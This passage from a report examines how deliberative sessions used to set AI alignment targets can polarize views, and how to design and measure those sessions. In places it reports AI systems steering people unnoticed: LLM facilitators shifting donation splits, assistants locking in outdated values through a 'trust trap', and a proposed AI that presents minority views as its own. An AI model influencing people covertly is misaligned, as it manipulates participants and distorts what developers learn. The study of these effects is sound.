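Still, keeping the answers from both before and after the discussion is the most defensible choice for a project whose groups were like-minded and had no balanced briefing. It takes little extra work, and a developer who keeps only the later answers can't tell how much the discussion changed them.

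### Targets for values that change

Both surveys describe people at a particular time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. Tomašev and colleagues built a mathematical model of what could follow if AI assistants keep serving values that people would otherwise have outgrown, a danger they call value lock-in.

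In their model, several forces act on a user's values at each step. One pulls them toward the assistant's record of what the user values, with strength α, and another pulls them toward the values that would work best in current social conditions, with strength w. If the record never changes, and friends' influence and random variation are left out, the user settles at

(α × recorded values + w × best-fitting values) / (α + w)

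When the two forces are equally strong, this is halfway between them. So if a distorted session put the record 0.09 too high, users' own values would end up 0.045 too high, and later surveys would seem to confirm the original result. The halfway figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how strong the forces really are. But AI can change people's minds. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 percent for at least two months.

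People might not notice the problem if the assistant agrees with them. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people use an assistant more when its record matches their current values, whether or not those values are still good for them. The paper calls this a trust trap.

They conclude that targets should adapt. Their assistant updates its record by the rule

new record = (1 − λ) × old record + λ × current values

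where λ (lambda) sets the speed. The same rule could apply to a target that a developer revises after each round of public sessions. If λ is 0.2, a single session that shifts 0.09 too far moves the target by only 0.018, and later rounds gradually undo the error. But if every session shifts in the same direction, the target eventually absorbs the whole 0.09. Slow updating therefore protects against chance but not against a consistent bias, such as a tendency for groups to favor caution because it is easier to defend aloud.

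Beltoft and colleagues propose a constitution that citizens and a committee repeatedly draft, test and revise. In their simulation, the document stayed stable even when half the citizens were malicious, as long as 75 percent of the committee had good intentions. Group polarization is a different threat because it can happen without bad intentions, and a committee of well-meaning people who agree with one another could be especially prone to it.

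### Attitudes and priorities

Most of the experiments measured attitudes to single proposals, such as a treaty or a rule about stored conversations. An alignment target often also has to set priorities among values. Beltoft and colleagues say that a constitution defines what a system should prioritize and balance as well as what it should avoid. People may rate both privacy and helpfulness at 9 out of 10, but those ratings don't determine whether a chatbot should give a user a neighbor's phone number. Discussion could raise both ratings without changing which value people put first, or it could reverse the order while hardly moving either rating.

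What a project can learn depends on the kind of question it uses. Konya and colleagues explain that agreement votes, as on Polis, can't produce a full ranking, because a person who agrees with two statements hasn't said which she prefers. Choices between pairs do produce a ranking, but someone who dislikes every option can answer the same way as someone who likes them all. The platform Remesh collects both. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses a survey in which respondents rate individual considerations and rank priorities before and after deliberation, although the respondents are AI agents.

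Engineers need the priorities because values conflict during training as well. Ali and colleagues found that about a fifth of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware were also rated toxic. Models trained only to reduce toxicity reduced it by 0.243, while those trained on both qualities reduced it by 0.159 and were not significantly more emotionally aware. Someone has to decide whether the smaller reduction in toxicity is acceptable, and separate ratings of the two qualities aren't enough to decide that.

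Rankings are also harder to combine than ratings. Suppose three people rank three values for a chatbot:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Privacy | Honesty | Kindness |
| Ben | Honesty | Kindness | Privacy |
| Cleo | Kindness | Privacy | Honesty |

Two of the three people put privacy above honesty, two put honesty above kindness, and two put kindness above privacy. These majorities form a cycle, so the group has no order of priority to give the chatbot. Konya and colleagues see deliberation as a way out of such deadlocks, because it lets preferences change. If Cleo adopts Ana's order, privacy beats each of the other two values by two votes to one, and all three people put honesty above kindness, so the group's order is privacy, honesty, kindness. But one person's change of mind has decided the target, and it matters a great deal whether Ana gave Cleo a good reason or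 Cleo was just tired of being the one who disagreed.

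## Session designs that limit the distortion or measure it

An organizer who doesn't want Cleo to give in out of tiredness can change the session to reduce the pressure on her to agree, or leave it as it is and measure how far it moves people. Researchers have suggested many changes, but Luskin and colleagues point out that there is little systematic evidence on what any single one does. Deliberative polls, for instance, use several at once.

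| Design choice | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| No request for consensus | As part of a package, in deliberative polls |
| No show of hands | As part of a package, in deliberative polls |
| Balanced briefing | As part of a package |
| Rules and a trained moderator | Together, in one Finnish experiment |
| Private ratings | As a way to detect influence, not to prevent it |
| Assigned dissenter | Alone, but mostly on other kinds of decision |
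| Separate sessions, then mixed ones | Once, with no control group |

### Less pressure to agree

When an organizer requires a consensus, participants tend to converge. Luskin and colleagues think any group decision can have a similar effect, since members who see a majority forming have a reason to join it. Convergence can also make the group more extreme if most of the members who give way are moderates.

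An organizer can avoid this by asking each person privately for her own answer and never asking the group for one. Developers lose little, since they can combine the answers themselves. The German experiment on donations to refugees comes closest to a separate test, but it compared two voting rules, and every group still had to make a decision.

Moderators don't always run the session the organizer planned. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* examined discussions in four American cities about whether young people should be able to consent to HIV prevention trials themselves. Facilitators were supposed to encourage movement toward consensus. Of their 242 remarks about consensus, 149 encouraged it and 93 discouraged it. The number of discouraging remarks ranged from three in Baltimore to 47 in Chicago. An organizer who wants no pressure to agree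 should therefore check session recordings as well as the moderators' instructions.

Deliberative polls ban shows of hands, which gives participants fewer positions to compare with their own. The ban is easy to get around, because someone who lists four benefits and no drawbacks has made her position plain. It also makes disagreement harder to see in identity-matched groups. This is a drawback for advocates of women-only sessions, who hope that women will discover how much other women disagree with them.

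Private ratings can reveal influence that a group's public answer hides, as when the Austrian participants privately voted for an algorithm after their groups had rejected it. They don't prevent any of these pressures, and the Colorado groups polarized even though members gave their ratings on private forms. Participants should give ratings before anyone speaks and again after the discussion, and say each time how sure they are, because scores alone can't show whether people have become more certain of their views.

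### Arguments the group doesn't have

A balanced briefing gives a like-minded group some of the arguments its members would not think of. If Sunstein is right, briefings are the main reason deliberative polls seldom polarize. But those polls also have mixed groups, moderators and experts, so we can't tell from them what a briefing does alone. A briefing also covers only what its writers thought of. The California broadband panel, for example, raised identity theft, which the organizers had left out. It therefore makes sense to update the material after the first few sessions, as long as all the groups being compared get the same version.

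The Finnish experiment on the Swedish language is the best evidence that rules and a moderator help, although the effect was small. A moderator can also change the result. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* presents a mathematical model of a facilitator who wants as much agreement as possible. In one example, 80 citizens start on one side and 75 on the other. The facilitator asks selected people to think about the question from another perspective, and on average half of them change their minds. Leading the group toward the larger side would give that side 100 supporters after one round, while leading it toward the smaller side would give that side 105. A facilitator seeking the most agreement would therefore choose whom to ask in a way that overturns the original majority.

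Software can make moderation more uniform. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in which Stanford's online platform took every group of eight to ten people through the same agenda. Differences between groups are then less likely to come from their moderators, though the agenda itself could still be unfair.

An assigned dissenter, or devil's advocate, argues against whatever the group seems to favor. This supplies missing arguments and may make it easier for quieter members to disagree. But everyone knows the dissenter was assigned the role, and an objection that nobody in the room believes is easy to ignore. Psychologists have long compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) cites several of the experiments.

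Having a language model play devil's advocate doesn't remove the difficulty. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people assign to such models, cites a study by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI that challenged the majority did little to improve how groups used AI advice. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) recommends that these systems adapt their style to the group and not dissent throughout, but adds that they struggle to follow a live discussion.

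People may take disagreement more seriously when it comes from their own side. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that either represented their own party and disagreed with them or represented the other party and agreed with them. These conversations reduced polarization, but they were one-to-one, so the result may not hold in a group. Still, an organizer who wants a dissenter for a women's session would probably do better to find a woman who disagrees than to ask someone to pretend to.

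Holding separate sessions before mixed ones could combine the advantages of both, because people first work out what they think among others like them and then hear from everyone else. Yang and Bachmann studied this sequence in Winterthur. The like-minded round always came first there, so an organizer who repeats the study could reverse the order for half the participants.

### Language models before and during the discussion

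Li and colleagues designed their experiment with typed discussions mainly to test whether AI could help people prepare. They randomly assigned 1,173 people to three conditions and formed 391 groups of three, each with people from the same condition. In the first condition, people spent seven minutes chatting with a language model about the policy they were going to discuss. The model's instructions were to stay neutral and help them explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. In the second, people answered similar questions in writing by themselves, and in the third, they watched an unrelated video.

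The same language model, with different instructions, then scored the discussions for qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. About 62 percent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The improvement came mostly from groups that contained both sides. One-sided groups, which are the most likely to polarize, scored lower overall and about the same in all three conditions, so the chatbot had no detectable effect on the quality of their discussions.

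Reflecting without the chatbot may make opinions more extreme. Before the discussion, people who had answered the questions in writing held more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video, but the difference was small and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The chatbot affected when people moved more than how far they moved. By the end, people in every condition had moved about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. Before meeting their group, those who had used the chatbot had moved 0.42 points, compared with 0.24 for those who had watched the video. This could help developers collect values, because people who rate a rule after reflecting but before meeting anyone give a considered answer that no other participant has influenced.

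The chatbot might have influenced it. In this experiment, average opinions moved in the same direction with or without the chatbot, but other chatbots may be less neutral. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that people who had first talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinions expressed more agreement in the human discussion that followed.

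A language model can also lead the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people helped divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members of three-person groups privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed the split by text for five minutes, and then privately split the budget again. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence on the actual donations.

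One study, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on three models. The other, with 675 people, compared two styles of facilitator with no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarized the conversation, while the other looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and tried to correct them.

The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median score after the first discussion was already 91 out of 100. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the transcripts show that participation was about as uneven with a facilitator as without one. The variance in how many messages each member sent was 2.2 without a facilitator and 2.4 and 2.1 with the two facilitation styles.

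The facilitators did change where the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-correcting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more like a natural starting point by repeating splits that participants had proposed. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but with nine charities and two facilitator styles, chance would rarely produce even one difference as statistically strong as these.

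The study shows that a facilitator can shift a group's answer without changing how much its members agree or making them distrust the process, so a satisfaction survey would not detect the shift. It doesn't show which division was closer to what people valued. A developer that used its own model to run public sessions could end up training the next model partly on the current model's tendencies.

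### Who writes down the result

In the best-known earlier work, AI wrote the group's answer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a later step in the procedure, in which the members of each group criticized the winning statement and the system drafted four revised versions.

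Because everything was in writing, nobody could talk over anyone else. But members could still tell roughly where the others stood from the winning statement, which the system had chosen for its ability to win agreement. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

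Researchers have since questioned whether consensus should be the goal and tried other outputs. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should help people reflect and exchange views without reaching conclusions for them. *Habermolt* (2026) instead delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, because people have limited time to read and reply. It also discusses work on replacing the single statement with a slate of several, chosen to represent different opinions in proportion to their support. A slate lets a developer see disagreement that a consensus statement would hide.

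Even when nobody asks for consensus, a summary can lose minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models. For each of two questions in the study, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Each model then summarized the opinions, and a program trained on human judgments scored how well the summary represented each person, from 0 to 1.

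Every model represented people who saw themselves as a minority less well than it represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Random splits of the same opinions produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002. The minority gaps are small in absolute terms, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07 in overall quality. The scoring program's judgments correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.48.

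The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly not the ones with unusual opinions. Those who felt alone often wrote hesitantly, even when their views were common, and some of the most unusual opinions came from people who didn't know their views were unusual. So an organizer can't protect minority views just by asking who feels left out.

Keeping some of the participants' own sentences is safer. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a representative set. One standard, justified representation, guarantees a place for opinions with enough supporters, but it can be too weak. If there are seven places, two very popular statements might satisfy it, and the other five would not have to represent anyone. Whatever the method, the organizer can send the result to the participants and ask each privately what is missing.

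### A plan with three arms

Suppose a developer wants to know whether separate sessions change what one community thinks of a rule, such as that a chatbot should never guess a user's ethnicity. Community members rate the rule from 1 to 7 in a survey, and the organizers randomly assign them to three arms. Some join matched groups of six community members. Others join mixed groups of three community members and three outsiders. The rest only answer the surveys. At the end, everyone rates the rule again, and the analysis uses only the community members' ratings.

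| Arm | Average change (invented) |
|---|---|
| Matched groups | +0.8 |
| Mixed groups | +0.3 |
| Survey only | +0.1 |

People who only answered the surveys moved by 0.1, so being asked twice probably accounts for that much of the change in every arm. The rest is

matched discussion: 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7

mixed discussion: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

difference that goes with group makeup: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

A developer who ran only matched groups would see the full 0.8 but couldn't break it down. Without the mixed arm, the developer couldn't rule out that any discussion of the rule would produce the 0.7.

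The comparison works only if the arms differ in nothing else. Both kinds of group need the same briefing, rules and length, and each moderator should lead some of each. If the survey-only arm doesn't read the briefing, the 0.7 includes the briefing's effect, but the 0.5 does not. People also drop out of discussions more often than surveys, as they did in Meta's 2023 forum. The organizers can reduce this problem by assigning people to arms after they arrive for the session and inviting the survey-only arm to a discussion on a later day.

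The first ratings also show which matched groups were like-minded. If only those groups shifted, shared opinion is a likelier cause than shared identity.

Each arm needs several groups because the members of a group influence one another. With one matched group and one mixed group, a single persuasive speaker could produce the whole difference of 0.5, and more people in the same two rooms wouldn't help much. Parisi and colleagues calculated their sample size in groups for this reason. For two separate arms, the usual formula is

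groups per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the average change from group to group and d is the difference to detect. The two constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.2 and those of groupmates have a correlation of 0.1. For groups of six, s is then 0.6, and detecting a difference of 0.5 takes 23 groups per arm. With four groups per arm, the margin of error would be at least 0.8, which is larger than the difference itself.

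The real difference may well be smaller. The British experiment found that single-party groups shifted about 0.06 more than mixed ones on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.36 on this scale. Detecting a difference of that size would take 44 groups per arm. These group counts are too low for the mixed arm, because averages of three people vary more than averages of six.

### Is the shift a distortion?

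Suppose everyone started at an average of 5.0, and the matched groups ended at 5.8 and the mixed groups at 5.3. If the community's full-consideration average is 6.0, the matched groups came closest to it, and something in the mixed groups held people back. If it is 5.0, the matched groups ended up furthest from it. The three arms would produce the same figures in both cases. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes full-consideration attitudes, so a larger sample wouldn't show which case is true. But further checks can make one more likely.

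The organizers can survey all three arms again after a few weeks. If the matched groups' change has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 while the survey-only arm is still at 0.1, most of the discussion's effect was temporary. That would suggest people had gone along with the group, though they may also have forgotten good arguments. A lasting change is only weak evidence that the discussion improved people's views, because people can get used to an opinion they adopted for a bad reason.

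Organizers can also check whether separate groups from the same community agree. An average shift of 0.8 could mean that nearly every group moved up by about that much, or that half moved up by 2 and half moved down by 0.4. In the second case, the result depended on which group people joined, and the developer learns little about the community from the average. With the figures above, averages for groups of six would have a standard deviation of about 0.49 even if participants didn't influence each other, so organizers should look for variation well beyond that.

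If several groups agree, a chance event in one room is unlikely to explain the result, but the groups could still share a bias. They may all have read the same slanted briefing or found the cautious answer easier to defend aloud. Half the groups could begin with the case for the rule and half with the case against it, to test whether the starting point determines their conclusion.

The most informative check is probably to present the arguments that a group missed. The organizers compare transcripts from the matched and mixed groups and list the serious points that the matched groups never raised. After the second survey, a random half of the matched participants hear these points, and the other half hear a summary of their own group's discussion. Everyone then rates the rule again. If the average change falls to 0.3 among those who heard the new arguments but stays at 0.8 among the rest,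 the group had probably relied on a one-sided set of arguments. If it stays at 0.8 in both halves, the view has held up under a fair test, although people whose views have hardened might also dismiss good objections.

AI can help find arguments that a group is missing. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot widened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried a related tool with 19 students discussing how to make their campus more sustainable, nearly all of them young and committed to the cause. The tool used their conversation to create fictional people with a stake in the outcome, such as a local shop owner worried about costs. The students found this useful, and some of the shop owner's concerns appeared in their questions for an expert panel.

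The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but there was no control group and they had taken part in other discussions that day. One student warned that invented people could become a poor substitute for inviting real ones. Language models tend to caricature minorities, so it is safer to use them to suggest arguments and then ask real people whether they would make those arguments.

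### What this costs

With 23 groups in each discussion arm, the plan needs 69 outsiders and 207 people from the community, not counting those in the survey-only arm. The STELA project, by comparison, had 9 to 12 people per community. The sessions also take time. The antibiotic polls, for example, lasted about ten hours over two days. A small community may not have enough willing members, and asking the same few people repeatedly would burden them.

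The mixed arm has its own drawback. Some people speak less freely in mixed company, so the organizers would be putting them in a worse conversation partly to get a comparison. Yang and Bachmann quote a participant in Winterthur who told the organizers that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say" during group work. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an experiment with 16 groups in which people holding majority and minority opinions generally moved toward each other after contact, but the minority moved further.

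This affects the measurement as well as the participants. If community members in mixed groups keep quiet or defer to the others, their small change of 0.3 is itself a distortion, and a developer who treated it as the unbiased answer would correct in the wrong direction. The organizers should record who speaks and ask participants privately whether they held anything back. They should also avoid seating a community member alone among outsiders, so the plan puts three in each mixed group.

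*Who Does What?* describes another possible remedy, in which people in the minority privately tell an AI what they think and the AI presents their view to the group as its own. This protects the minority, but it misleads the others about whose view it is and may make the view easier to dismiss. Moderators could instead read out anonymous comments and say they came from people in the room.

A project that can't afford all three arms should keep the private ratings and the survey-only group, which are the cheapest parts, and run several small sessions instead of a few large ones. It could then estimate how much matched discussion changed people's answers, but not how much of the change came from putting similar people together.
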